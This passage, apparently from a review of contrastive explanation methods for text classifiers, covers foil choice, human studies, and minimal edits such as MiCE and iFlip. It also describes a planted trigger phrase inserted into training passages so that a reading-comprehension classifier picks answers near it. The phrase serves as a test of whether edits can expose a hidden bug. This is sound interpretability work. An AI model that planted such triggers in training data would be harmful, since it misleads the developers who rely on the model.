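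This limits what we can infer about errors from the high correlations for RoBERTa. They are averages over the whole test set, on which the three RoBERTa models classified 87 to 89 per cent of the biographies correctly. In many of these, one label was presumably well ahead. Errors are more common when two labels are close, and the explanations should differ more in those cases. Eberle and colleagues don't report a separate correlation for misclassified texts, which is the figure a developer would most want.

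How close the labels are in meaning also matters. RoBERTa's contrastive and ordinary explanations were more alike for the eight classes of animals than for the five medical occupations, despite the larger number of classes. An article about a spider shares little vocabulary with one about a frog, and RoBERTa classified about 98 per cent of the animal texts correctly. Adding labels does not necessarily make a foil more useful if the new labels are easy to tell apart.

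Eberle and colleagues note that even their medical occupations, such as dentist and psychologist, may have been too different. They add that the result could differ with hundreds of labels close in meaning. The link with certainty makes this plausible. The datasets with 64 to 150 labels described later would be a better test, but a full test would also need people to highlight words with and without a foil, as they did for the biographies.

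### Do people explain contrastively?

Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that people mark mostly the same words for a medical occupation whether or not they are given a foil.

One reason for caution is that the instructions for the group without a foil listed all five occupations at the start. An annotator explaining "surgeon" could have been contrasting it with the other four, and would then have marked many of the same words as someone given one of the four as a foil. The overlap is therefore consistent both with people not contrasting and with people contrasting without being asked to. The extra words are some evidence against the second reading, since someone trying to set a surgeon apart from a physician has little reason to mark "medical degree".

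Eberle and colleagues also chose the two groups differently. Annotators who would be shown a foil had to complete five practice texts beforehand, and only those who agreed enough with the others continued. This probably made that group's highlights more consistent.

The task also differed from debugging. People justified a correct label they had been given and never had to explain a surprising mistake, which is where philosophers and psychologists most expect a contrast. Eberle and colleagues say that highlights made this way show how people defend a decision afterwards, not how they reach it. The study therefore weakens the argument that contrastive explanations are better because they resemble what people would mark, but it doesn't settle whether they help someone who has just seen a classifier make a mistake.

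### Guessing what someone meant by "why"

It is easier to study whether people contrast without being asked by looking at how they understand questions. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he reportedly said that was where the money was. The reply is funny because listeners know the questioner meant "Why rob banks rather than nothing?", while Sutton answered "Why rob banks rather than something else?"

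Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) used this example in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* to introduce an experiment on how people infer an unstated foil. They wrote 15 short stories based on five scenarios and divided 200 participants into four groups. The first group read a question such as "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three contrasts the questioner had in mind. The second read the story without the outcome and chose what could happen next. The other two groups learned the outcome. One chose which alternative was closest to it, and the other chose what could have happened instead.

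The first group's choices of foil correlated at 0.58 with expectations formed before the outcome, at 0.62 with closeness, and at 0.82 with what could have happened instead, which was the best predictor in every analysis. People seem to work out the foil from what the questioner might have expected, given what they now know about the situation. For example, people who learn that Sally opened the window may infer that she wanted cooler air, so turning on the air conditioning becomes a natural alternative.

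This matters for tools that choose the foil for the user, which commonly pick the second most probable label. Besch and Gerstenberg's closeness is a judgement about events, not probabilities, but the result suggests that the nearest alternative is often not the one a person has in mind. When the gold label is known, a tool can avoid this problem by using it as the foil.

Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the stories to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B chose the same foil as most people in 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2 in 10, and the much smaller Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B in 6 and 5. Random guessing would match in 5. Unlike people's choices, the models' choices of foil did not follow reliably from their own answers about what could have happened. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that chatbot users may need to state the foil explicitly. Newer models may do better, and the stories concern people's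 actions, not labels, but stating the foil takes only a few words.

### Explanations that anticipate a person's mistake

Contrastive explanations could be more useful to the reader than ordinary ones even if both use mostly the same words. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested this in an experiment where the foil was the wrong answer that a person was likely to give.

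Participants had to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. One was Natalie, a 62-year-old who does little exercise and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. A simulated AI system recommended pilates for her. The ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates: its intensity, its benefits and its indoor group setting. The contrastive explanation included the fact that many people would choose resistance training, and compared the two exercises: resistance training was better for building muscle, but pilates did more for flexibility.

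The method resembles subtracting logits. Buçinca and colleagues built a scoring formula from an expert's choices, with separate terms for intensity, each goal and each preference. They subtracted the foil's terms from the fact's, dropped every term that came to zero, and had GPT-4 turn the rest into sentences. A second formula, built from ordinary people's choices, predicted the foil.

The analysis covered 628 people in five groups. Each person made 5 choices alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then 5 more alone. The table shows the share of correct answers in the last 5, adjusted for how well people did in the first 5.

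| Help during the 14 choices | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% |
| Contrastive, the person's own first answer as foil | 43% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% |

People who had seen a predicted foil learned significantly more than those who had seen ordinary explanations (p = 0.02), though the effect was fairly small, at about a third of a standard deviation. Explanations with a random foil also contrasted two options, but people who had seen them did little better than those who had seen ordinary explanations. This suggests that predicted foils helped because they addressed a mistake people tend to make. The evidence for this is weaker, because the difference between predicted and random foils fell just short of significance (p = 0.09).

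People did not learn more when the foil was their own answer than when it was a predicted one, though their own answer would seem ideal. Using their own answer also made them feel less competent and less in control, perhaps because the system told them they were wrong each time they disagreed with it.

The AI was wrong in 4 of the 14 choices, and the contrast did not help people notice. They accepted 58 per cent of its wrong suggestions both with ordinary explanations and with predicted foils. Buçinca and colleagues point out that in these cases the foil was also wrong, and usually worse, so the explanation compared two bad options and made the AI's look better. But for a developer who knows the gold label, the foil is the right answer.

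Other evidence on usefulness is also mixed. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a paper on software agents that act on explicit beliefs and goals, reports that contrastive explanations were significantly shorter than full ones. It also cites a study of automated driving by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding but did help them decide who was accountable for a collision or near miss. Finding out why a classifier mislabeled a text is a similar task, but no participants in that study or the exercise experiment were asked to do it.

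## Finding the smallest change to the text that changes the label

The explanations compared so far give every word a score. A developer who sees a mistake could instead ask how the text would have to differ for the classifier to output the right label. The developer can search for an answer by altering the text, running the classifier on the result, and repeating until the label changes. The difference in labels is a fact about the classifier, but how well it explains the mistake depends largely on how small and natural the alteration is.

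### Adding words until the mistake returns

The simplest alteration is to hide part of the text. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, use it to build contrastive highlights. They look for the longest part of the text on which the model predicts the foil, and then for the fewest extra words that bring the fact back. Those extra words are the explanation. If $m(h)$ is the label that the model gives when it sees only the set of words $h$, the two steps are

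$$h_Q = \underset{h:\; m(h) = Q}{\operatorname{argmax}} |h| \qquad \text{and} \qquad h_P = \underset{h \supset h_Q:\; m(h) = P}{\operatorname{argmin}} |h|$$

and the explanation consists of the words in $h_P$ that are not in $h_Q$.

One example is a news article headlined "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit". Its gold label was business, but a BERT classifier labelled it science and technology. Given only the body of the article, the classifier correctly predicted business. Adding any one of "Siemens", "Users" or "Cell" from the headline brought the error back (BERT splits "Cellphone" into pieces).

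Masking one word at a time could easily miss such overlapping cues, but a contrastive highlight avoids this by starting with a part of the text that the model classifies correctly. However, "Siemens" is also the first word of the body, so the headline added nothing new by naming the company. Since three such different words could each change the label, the body was probably already close to the boundary between the two labels. The highlight doesn't show how close it was, but the logit gap would.

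The search can also be slow. Finding the extra words is easy here, because one word is enough and the headline has only ten to try. The longest starting part is harder to find, because the article's 42 words have more than four trillion subsets, although only 903 of them are unbroken stretches of text.

A person can choose the starting part instead, which Jacovi and Goldberg think is more useful. In the invented biography, a developer might pick "operates on patients" as evidence for "surgeon". If the model does not predict "surgeon" from those words alone, it did not treat them as the evidence the developer thought they were. If it does, the extra words are what outweighed them.

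Jacovi and Goldberg were responding to a flaw in earlier systems, where one network selected words and a second predicted the label from them. The first network could determine the label itself and encode it in its choice of words. To test for this, they trained a separate classifier to predict a system's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, it was right 54 per cent of the time for one system and 69 per cent for another, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. With contrastive highlights, the model labels the full text before anyone selects words, and running it on the selected words confirms their effect on its decision. The model must handle texts with most words missing, so Jacovi and Goldberg included such texts in its training.

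### Letting a second model rewrite the text

A highlight, like a word score, can't identify a word whose absence affected the prediction. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) therefore explains a prediction with a contrastive edit, which can insert, replace or delete words.

They show that the edit depends on the foil, using the question "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?" and the answer "the drawer". If the foil is "on the bed", the edit deletes "not". If the foil is "in the laundry hamper", it changes "clean" to "dirty". In the invented biography, masking "oral" only made surgeon as likely as dentist, while replacing it with "spinal" could make surgeon more likely.

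Ideally, the search would find the text $x'$ closest to the original $x$ that the classifier $f$ labels with the foil:

$$\underset{x'}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = Q$$

There are too many possible texts to check them all, so MiCE, a method from Ross and colleagues, uses a second model, the editor, to propose likely ones. The editor is a version of T5, which can fill gaps in a text.

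The editor first has to learn which words go with which label. MiCE takes texts from the classifier's training data, masks between 20 and 55 per cent of each one, writes the label in front, and trains T5 to restore the missing words. It masks the words with the largest gradients for that label's logit, since these are most likely to depend on the label. The label can be the gold label or the classifier's prediction, so MiCE also works without gold labels.

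To explain a prediction, MiCE then searches in rounds:

1. It writes the foil in front of the text and masks a percentage of the words, again choosing those with large gradients.
2. The editor fills the gaps in 15 different ways, and the classifier labels each result.
3. MiCE tries four percentages between 0 and 55 by binary search, masking fewer words if the last percentage produced the foil and more if it didn't.
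4. If nothing has produced the foil, MiCE keeps the three candidates with the highest foil probability and starts the next round from them (a beam search). It gives up after three rounds.

The search stops once an edit makes the classifier predict the foil. If several edits succeed, Ross and colleagues evaluate the smallest. The method uses the foil both as the label in front of the text and as the target when checking the classifier's prediction. The gradients only help decide where to edit, so it matters less that their size doesn't show whether a word favours the fact or the foil.

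### Flip rate, edit size and fluency

Ross and colleagues measure flip rate, edit size and fluency. The flip rate is the share of texts for which the method finds an edit that produces the foil. Edit size is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original into the edited text, divided by the number of words in the original. Replacing "oral" in the 14-word biography gives an edit size of 7 per cent. Fluency compares how well a language model predicts each word of the two texts from the words around it. A value of 1 means that the two texts are equally predictable.

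Fluency matters because a classifier may react to garbled text in itself, as it may to blanks.

MiCE was tested on RoBERTa classifiers for three tasks: classifying film reviews with two labels, classifying newsgroup posts into six topics, and answering reading comprehension questions, where the labels are the possible answers. The foil was always the classifier's second most probable label. The table shows the flip rate and average edit size for the full method and two weaker versions.

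| Version of MiCE | Film reviews | Newsgroups | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100%, 17.3% | 99.2%, 26.1% | 91.5%, 33.1% |
| Editor trained with random masking | 100%, 25.7% | 96.8%, 37.8% | 79.9%, 44.0% |
| Editor without additional training | 99.5%, 36.0% | 94.1%, 41.8% | not tested |

Average fluency for the full method was between 0.97 and 0.98. Training the editor on gold labels instead of the classifier's predictions raised the flip rate for reading comprehension to 94.5 per cent and otherwise changed little.

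On film reviews, even the untrained editor nearly always changed the label, because it had hundreds of attempts and the classifier checked each one. The flip rate is therefore a poor measure of how good an explanation is, and edit size distinguishes the versions of the editor much better. Naming the foil during the search helped little unless the editor had also seen labels in training. Edits to the reviews changed 36.9 per cent of the words when the editor never saw a label, 36.2 per cent when it saw one only during the search, 32.7 per cent when it saw one only in training, and 17.3 per cent when it saw one at both stages.

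Yet 17.3 per cent of a 200-word review is about 35 words, and a third of a reading passage is large for a minimal change. A developer still has to work out which changes mattered. The tests used only the nearest rival label as the foil, so the edits might be larger for errors in which the model ranked the gold label fifth.

Edits can be fluent on average without all making sense. To move a post about a baseball stadium from the recreation topic to the "alt" topic, which includes an atheism group, the editor replaced one team name after another with "Atheists", so that the "New York Football Atheists" moved stadium. Repeated words are easy to predict, so the fluency measure may not penalise such a text much. Another edit changed a trip to Chicago for a Cubs game into one for "Christian immersion". A reader can see that the topic changed from baseball to religion, but other methods name that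 change automatically.

### An error about a joke, and a habit of reading scores

In one of the reading passages, George takes Mark up in a small plane and performs tricks. Afterwards, Mark thanks George for "those two trips". George is surprised, and Mark explains that they were his first and his last. The question asks how often Mark went up in George's plane. The classifier answered "twice" instead of "only once".

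With "only once" as the foil, MiCE left most of the story unchanged and rewrote the conversation at the end. Mark now thanks George for "those tricks", and the mention of two trips is gone. The edit traces the error to the joke, and Ross and colleagues suggest that a developer could then check whether the classifier has trouble with non-literal language in general.

A simpler possibility is that the classifier matched "two" in the passage with "twice" among the answers. The edit removed both the joke and the number, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. A developer could test them by adding an irrelevant "two" to other passages, or by writing similar jokes without a number. The edit is useful because it narrows the search from a whole passage to a few sentences and helps the developer choose what to test next.

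Looking at many edits can give better evidence than guessing from one. In one film review, MiCE changed little besides the score at the end, from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier switched from positive to negative even though the text was still full of praise. Ross and colleagues then selected the 902 of 5,000 reviews in which MiCE had changed at most 5 per cent of the words. They counted how often it removed or inserted each word, compared with how common the word was in the reviews.

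When MiCE made positive reviews negative, four of the five words it removed most disproportionately were the scores "10/10", "8/10", "7/10" and "9". When it made negative reviews positive, it tended to remove "4/10" and "4" and insert "10". The classifier had evidently learned to rely on scores, and in some reviews a score could outweigh the rest of the text.

The analysis doesn't show how often the classifier relies on scores. Reviews that need only a tiny edit are the ones in which a single word can decide the label, so scores should be more prominent among them than among the other 82 per cent. Whether relying on scores is a fault also depends on the classifier's purpose. A score is good evidence of what a reviewer thought, but a classifier that relies on scores may do badly on reviews without them.

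### A test with a planted bug

Like Jacovi and colleagues with their planted words, Ross and colleagues tried to recover a fault they had planted themselves. In a tenth of the training passages for reading comprehension, they inserted "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the correct answer, to teach a classifier to choose whichever answer came near this phrase. This classifier was 84 per cent accurate on the test set, the same as the normal one, so accuracy alone could not reveal the bug.

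In one passage, a father sends all four of his children to the same university. The question asks how many of them went, and the classifier correctly answered "all". To get the answer "three", MiCE inserted a sentence saying that three of them got good marks there. The classifier switched to "three", even though the passage still said that all four had gone.

The planted phrase wasn't in the original passage, so scoring the passage's own words could not have exposed it. This is the strongest case for using edits rather than highlights. Across the test, 17.2 per cent of the edits contained the phrase, far below the 96 to 98 per cent that Jacovi and colleagues reported. But their method only had to pick out a word already in the text, while MiCE had to generate a phrase.

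The 17.2 per cent is hard to interpret, though, because MiCE normally trains the editor on the same texts as the classifier. If a tenth of this editor's training passages also contained the phrase, always next to the right answer, it might have written the phrase fairly often whatever the classifier relied on. An editor trained without the phrase would be unlikely to produce those exact words. Running the same editor against the normal classifier would show how much of the figure is due to the bug, but Ross and colleagues don't report this comparison.

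### Cost, and edits that are not minimal

MiCE is slow because it runs the editor and the classifier once for every candidate, with up to 60 candidates in the first round and up to 180 in each later round. A film review took about 15 seconds, and at that rate the 5,000 reviews in the test take roughly 21 hours. Each new foil also requires a new search, whereas masking gives the logits for every foil at once. With a hundred labels, searching for all 99 foils for a single text would take about 25 minutes at 15 seconds per search. Explaining an error with a known gold label takes only one search.

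The computation required is also why MiCE can't guarantee a minimal edit. Ross and colleagues suggest strictly defining an edit as minimal if no part of it would be enough to produce the foil. MiCE doesn't check this. When it changed a fond review of a William Holden film into a negative one, it replaced "Holden" with "Shakespeare" in one place, which probably wasn't necessary. One could undo each change in turn and keep only those that the foil depends on. This would take about 35 more runs of the classifier for an edit of 35 words, but the remaining text might no longer read naturally.

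At least some of MiCE's edits are longer than they need to be. Ross and colleagues compared them with edits by people who had rewritten film reviews to reverse the opinion, using the 76 reviews for which the human edit also changed the classifier's output to the foil. On average, people changed 14.9 per cent of the words and MiCE changed 17.9 per cent.

MiCE also changed only 29.8 per cent of the original words that people changed. Picking the same number of words at random would have given at most about 18 per cent, so the overlap is better than chance but small. This doesn't count against MiCE as an explanation of the classifier, because the people were trying to change the true label and may not have edited the words the classifier relied on. But it suggests that a text can have several good edits, so a developer who sees one can't assume it contains the only cause of the error.

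Measuring how far an edit is from the best one is hard when there is no single right answer. Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023) get around this in *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals* by feeding an editor its own output. Suppose an editor changes ten words to turn a negative review positive. Undoing those changes would make it negative again. If the editor instead changes fifteen words to make it negative, we know the second edit is not minimal, even without knowing the best edit.

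### How newer editors compare

Language models can now edit texts from a short instruction, without the special training that MiCE requires. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), they edit texts to explain their own labels, but they can also do this for a separate classifier, which makes them a direct alternative to MiCE.

In *CEval*, Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2024) compared several editors on 488 film reviews, with BERT as the classifier. Besides MiCE, they tested CREST, which trains a separate model to choose what to mask; GBDA, an attack designed to fool classifiers with fairly natural text; and Llama-2, a language model given an instruction and one example. They also included edits by experts and by crowd workers. GPT-3.5 rated the quality of the text from 1 to 5.

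| Editor | Labels changed | Average number of word pieces changed | Text quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 100% | 38.5 | 2.77 |
| GBDA | 97% | 46.1 | 2.30 |
| CREST | 71% | 70.5 | 2.27 |
| Llama-2 | 70% | 73.9 | 3.14 |
| Experts | 81% | 29.3 | 2.96 |
| Crowd workers | 85% | 25.0 | 2.93 |

MiCE changed the most labels and made smaller edits than the other automatic methods. Llama-2 wrote the best text but often failed to change the label. Results were similar on sentence pairs from a natural language inference dataset, where MiCE changed 85 per cent of the labels and Llama-2 changed 39 per cent.

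The experts reversed the opinion in each review without using the classifier, which was 89 per cent accurate and sometimes mislabelled the original or the edited version. If those mistakes were independent, a perfect reversal would change the output in about 80 per cent of cases ($0.89^2 + 0.11^2 \approx 0.80$), which is close to what the experts achieved. Llama-2 didn't use the classifier either, so its 70 per cent should be compared with 80 per cent rather than 100. MiCE could exceed 80 per cent, and so beat the experts, because it kept editing until this particular classifier changed its output.

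For debugging, the right goal is to find an edit that actually changes the classifier's label. An edit written without running the classifier reflects what should change the label, and the developer already knows that the classifier doesn't always behave as it should.

McAleese and Keane (2024) found the same division in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*. They compared CLOSS, which like MiCE uses the classifier's gradients and a language model to find replacements, with FIZLE, which only prompts a language model, in this case GPT-4-Turbo. On short film reviews, CLOSS changed 96 per cent of the labels and the simpler version of FIZLE changed 88 per cent. On a task where BERT decides whether a sentence answers a question, CLOSS changed 99 per cent and FIZLE only 42. FIZLE's text was more natural on both tasks. McAleese and Keane conclude that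 one can't always tell which words matter to a classifier without its gradients. Even a much better language model than GPT-4-Turbo, which is now old, would have to guess what an unfamiliar classifier responds to.

Fluency has to count as well. HotFlip, another attack method in their comparison, made smaller changes to the reviews than CLOSS did, but it produced the least natural text of any method and changed only 63 per cent of the labels.

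One remedy is to give the language model feedback on its failed edits. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model edits the text and the classifier labels the result. If the edit fails, the language model tries again with feedback, which can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that mattered most to the classifier, or the language model's own written criticism. Like MiCE, iFlip stops at the first edit that changes the label. Wang and colleagues found this important because further revisions sometimes undid a successful edit.

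With Llama-3.3-70B as the editor and written criticism as the feedback, iFlip changed BERT's label for 99.6 per cent of film reviews and 90 per cent of news articles, compared with 92 and 42 per cent for FIZLE. On the news articles, iFlip's edits were less similar in meaning to the original, scoring 0.53 against 0.71 for FIZLE, where 1 would mean no change. This trade-off is common. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), which introduced FIZLE, explains that an edit is more likely to change the label the more it departs from the original.

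But straying further from the original text doesn't fully explain iFlip's advantage. Another method that also revises its edits repeatedly, but without this feedback, strayed even further on the news articles (0.46) and changed only 64 per cent of the labels. iFlip did worse on sentence pairs, changing 57 per cent of the labels when it edited the first sentence and 68 per cent when it edited the second.

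These flip rates are not quite comparable with MiCE's original ones. Ross and colleagues counted an edit as a success only if it produced the foil, but the formulas in the three later comparisons count any change of label. This makes no difference with two labels, but with four news topics, an edit meant to change an article's label from sports to business would count as a success even if the new label was science. That edit would help explain why the classifier chose sports rather than science, when the question was why it chose sports rather than business. The difference could matter more with dozens of similar labels, where an edit aimed at one label can easily produce a similar one instead.

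The comparisons also don't show how much the edits help people. In a study by Wang and colleagues, three people rated edits of ten news articles and preferred iFlip's to those of two other methods. The sample was very small, and the raters judged how complete, satisfying and feasible the edits seemed, but did not have to find the cause of a classifier's mistake.

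## What the smallest difference leaves out

An edit or a highlighted word shows a developer where to look, but the developer still has to work out why the classifier treated the word as it did. Battogtokh and colleagues criticise contrastive methods for this. They describe the score of Jacovi and colleagues and the edits of Ross and colleagues as minimal, because both identify whatever best distinguishes the fact from the foil. In their view, such methods don't explain why a word distinguishes the two labels, because they don't show how the word relates to each label.

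Battogtokh and colleagues want an explanation to break each label's meaning into aspects and show which aspect connects a word to the label. For example, a label for messages about getting a spare card has one aspect about cards and another about extras, and the word "card" fits only the first. They argue this criticism in a single paragraph and don't test it.

### Three meanings of "minimal"

A method can be minimal in at least three ways, and each leaves out something different.

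Subtracting one logit from the other, or projecting the text's vector onto the direction between two labels, turns two numbers into one, so the result no longer shows how far a word moved each label's score. Jacovi and colleagues deliberately leave out whatever supports both labels equally. They compare this to explaining why a company hired someone rather than rejecting them. The person's application is one of the causes, but a sensible answer leaves it out because companies also reject people who applied.

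Jacovi and colleagues show only the highest-scoring word or pair of adjacent words for each foil in their examples of errors, so a reader can't tell whether the next word scored almost as high. But this is only a choice about what to display, since the method has already scored every word.

The smallest edit leaves out any evidence it didn't need to change. It can also combine two changes in one. In one of Ross and colleagues' examples, Ann gets a letter from someone who will meet her "at the train station", and the classifier, asked how Ann will travel, answered "by train". With "on foot" as the foil, MiCE replaced "the train station" with "your home on foot". The edit removed evidence for the fact and added evidence for the foil at the same time, so it doesn't show whether either change alone would have been enough.

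### Different words with the same score

A single number can leave out a lot, as an invented example shows. A delivery company's classifier receives the message "I have been waiting for my parcel since Tuesday and the tracking page is blank." The gold label is "lost parcel", but the classifier predicts "late delivery". The logits are 6 for late delivery, 5 for lost parcel and 3 for the third-ranked label, refund. Suppose that masking any of the four words below changes only the first two logits.

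| Word masked | Drop in late delivery | Drop in lost parcel | Change in the gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.462 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.462 |
| tracking | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0.462 |
| parcel | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A negative drop means the logit rises. Masking any of the first three words turns late delivery's lead of 1 into a deficit of 1, so by the sigmoid formula given earlier, each word scores 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462. A method that shows only the top word could show any of the three, although each would require a different repair.

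"Waiting" supports both labels, but it supports late delivery more strongly. People with lost parcels have been waiting too, so the word should count for both. The developer would want to strengthen the word's connection with lost parcels, perhaps by adding training messages about lost parcels that contain "waiting".

"Tuesday" supports only the "late delivery" label. A weekday is weak evidence of whether a parcel is late or lost, so the developer could check whether weekdays are more common in the training messages about late deliveries. If they are, adding weekdays to the messages about lost parcels might stop the classifier from relying on them.

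The word "tracking" has no effect on the label "late delivery" but counts against "lost parcel". The developer should look at the training messages about lost parcels, where the word may be rare. Annotators may also have given most messages that mention tracking a different label. If so, some of those messages may need relabelling.

"Parcel" scores zero, although it affects the logits more than any other word. Masking it leaves late delivery at 2 and lost parcel at 1, so the classifier would output "refund". The word is the reason the classifier was choosing between late delivery and lost parcel. The classifier needs no repair here, since both labels are about parcels. But if nearly all the words that strongly affect the logits in such messages scored zero, the developer might decide that the two labels are too similar to keep separate. The engineers who worked with Battogtokh and colleagues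 sometimes merge labels for reasons like this.

The same uncertainty affects the biography that Jacovi and colleagues' model labelled "physician" instead of "surgeon". Their method ranked "patients died" first, but the phrase could have counted for "physician", against "surgeon", or for both labels to different degrees.

### People want selected causes, but not necessarily one

One defence of short explanations is that people prefer them. Miller concludes from his survey that people rarely, if ever, expect the complete cause of an event, and Ross and colleagues cite similar research to justify keeping their edits small. In a later paper, *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller imagines a program that identifies a bird as a crow. The bird's beak, feathers, wings and feet are all reasons for that answer, but they don't help someone who asks why it isn't a magpie, because magpies have them too. A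 more useful answer is that magpies have white feathers.

This is a good reason to leave out "parcel", but not to hide how "waiting" or "tracking" affects each label. Lipton's condition covers both the fact and the foil. So does Miller's formal definition, in which a contrastive cause is a pair consisting of what was actually the case and what would have been the case if the foil had occurred. For the crow, the pair could be black feathers and partly white ones. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) points out that the definition also has a condition against discarding information unnecessarily. An explanation can therefore be selective, as people want, without being reduced to one number or one word.

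Short explanations may also make it easier for people to keep their existing beliefs. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) compares six ways of explaining why someone was refused a loan. Some give only the few features that made the difference, while others give every relevant factor. The paper hypothesizes that people value an explanation more when the selected features match their prior beliefs, and adds that fuller explanations tend to reduce bias. A developer who already suspected weekdays and saw only "Tuesday" in the explanation would have little reason to look at "waiting" or "tracking".

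### Comparing a word against every foil

A stronger reply for Jacovi and colleagues is that their method can rank every word and, for each word, every foil. In the invented example, masking any one of "waiting", "Tuesday" and "tracking" narrows late delivery's lead over lost parcel by 2. But masking them narrows its lead over refund by 3, 2 and 0 respectively, and masking "parcel" narrows it by 4. "Tracking" matters only when the foil is lost parcel, which suggests that it counts against that label. "Tuesday" matters equally against both foils, which suggests that it counts for late delivery.

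If we know how a word changes the gap between one label and each of the others, we know nearly everything about how it changes the logits. So the criticism that minimal methods hide how a word relates to each label applies to a single contrast, but not to the full set of contrasts.

Jacovi and colleagues made this kind of comparison for people's names and pronouns. When the model predicted "paralegal", masking them lowered paralegal's share by an average of 10.5 percentage points with attorney as the foil, 1.2 points with accountant and less than 0.03 with surgeon. But surgeon was probably far behind already, and the share changes little when the gap is large. We would need the changes in the raw gap to tell whether names and pronouns favored paralegal mainly over attorney.

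Another of their experiments shows how much a single contrast discards. They replaced each biography's vector with its projection onto the direction between the predicted occupation and a foil, and recomputed the probabilities of all 27 occupations. They then measured the distance between the new and original probabilities, which is zero when the two sets are identical.

| Predicted occupation | Close foil | Distance | Remote foil | Distance |
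|---|---|---|---|---|
| paralegal | attorney | 4.7 | surgeon | 0.8 |
| physician | surgeon | 3.9 | paralegal | 0.8 |
| attorney | paralegal | 2.2 | DJ | 0.5 |

Some change is unavoidable because the projection doesn't preserve how the other occupations compare with these two. But the change was much larger for the close foils. Most of what identifies someone as an attorney, such as legal vocabulary, probably also fits a paralegal, so the projection discards it. When the foil is a DJ, the same vocabulary separates the two labels, so the projection keeps it. A single contrast therefore leaves out the most when the labels are similar, which is also when developers are most likely to need a contrastive explanation.

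### What an edit shows about each label

The words an edit removes are likely to have supported the fact, and the words it inserts are likely to support the foil. Together, they sometimes reveal which aspect mattered. In the pillow-case example, changing "clean" to "dirty" changes the answer from the drawer to the laundry hamper, so a reader can see that cleanliness made the difference.

The edit to Ann's letter is harder to interpret because it inserts "on foot", the wording of the foil itself. The new answer may show only that the classifier matches answers to identical words in the passage, and it is little evidence of how the classifier used "the train station". A developer could test the two changes separately by running the classifier once with "the train station" removed and once with "on foot" added elsewhere in the letter. If removing the station were enough to change the answer,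 the original error would have depended on that phrase. If only the insertion worked, the edit would mostly show how to make the classifier choose the foil.

Even then, the developer would know only one way to change the prediction to the foil. The low overlap of 0.298 between MiCE's edits and people's edits suggests that there are often others.

### Reporting the effect on each label

The simplest reply to the criticism is to report both logit effects. Masking already produces both, so this takes almost no extra computation. Visser and colleagues do the equivalent for images, distinguishing features that affect both logits in the same direction, features that affect mainly one, and features that raise one while lowering the other. In the delivery example, this would separate "waiting" and "parcel" from "Tuesday" and "tracking", and the signs of the effects would distinguish "Tuesday" from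 "tracking".

Visser and colleagues also tested whether the features that best separate two labels affect only that distinction. They compared each of 12 image classes with increasingly distant foils. For each pair, they changed the two features that their method ranked highest, then compared the effect on the gap between the two labels with the effect on a broader distinction, such as dogs against everything else.

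For beagle against English foxhound, changing the top features also substantially affected the evidence that the animal was a dog. The effect was more specific to the pair when the foil was more distant. So a feature can rank first for a contrast and still carry a lot of evidence for both labels, which the difference alone wouldn't show.

The two effects need some care to interpret. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so if late delivery and lost parcel were the only labels, the effects (3, 1), (2, 0) and (0, −2) would all describe the same behaviour. They differ in the example because masking the words leaves the other labels' logits where they were. If $d_i$ is the drop in label $i$'s logit and there are $K$ labels, a developer can take account of the others by reporting

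$$\tilde d_i = d_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} d_j$$

This compares each label's drop with the average drop. The correction is often small for classifiers with one row of weights per label, because their logits tend to sum to nearly zero.

Even corrected effects show only how strongly a word relates to each label, not which aspect of the label is responsible. The developer learns that "tracking" counts against "lost parcel" by 2. The classifier might have learned that people who can track a parcel usually haven't lost it, and not taken into account that the page was blank. It might instead associate "tracking" with complaints about the website. Both explanations fit the same numbers, but they would call for different new training messages.

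The features that Visser and colleagues use have a similar problem. Their method finds visual patterns automatically and gives each a number, and people have to look at pieces of images to guess what each pattern represents.

### Stating what the fact and the foil have in common

Some recent work in formal logic gives reasons for both the fact and the foil, and states them as properties instead of scores. It can do this because the systems it explains follow explicit rules.

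Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, define an explanation with three parts: a reason for the fact ($\theta$), a reason for the foil ($\theta'$) and a part that both share ($\chi$). If $S$ describes the case to be explained, the parts must satisfy

$$S \models \theta \land \chi \models P \land \neg Q \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta' \land \chi \models Q \land \neg P$$

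Here $\models$ means "guarantees", $\land$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". The first reason and the shared part must be true of the case and guarantee the fact but not the foil. The second reason and the shared part must guarantee the foil but not the fact. Geibinger and colleagues choose the shortest explanation that meets these conditions and, if several are equally short, the one with the longest shared part.

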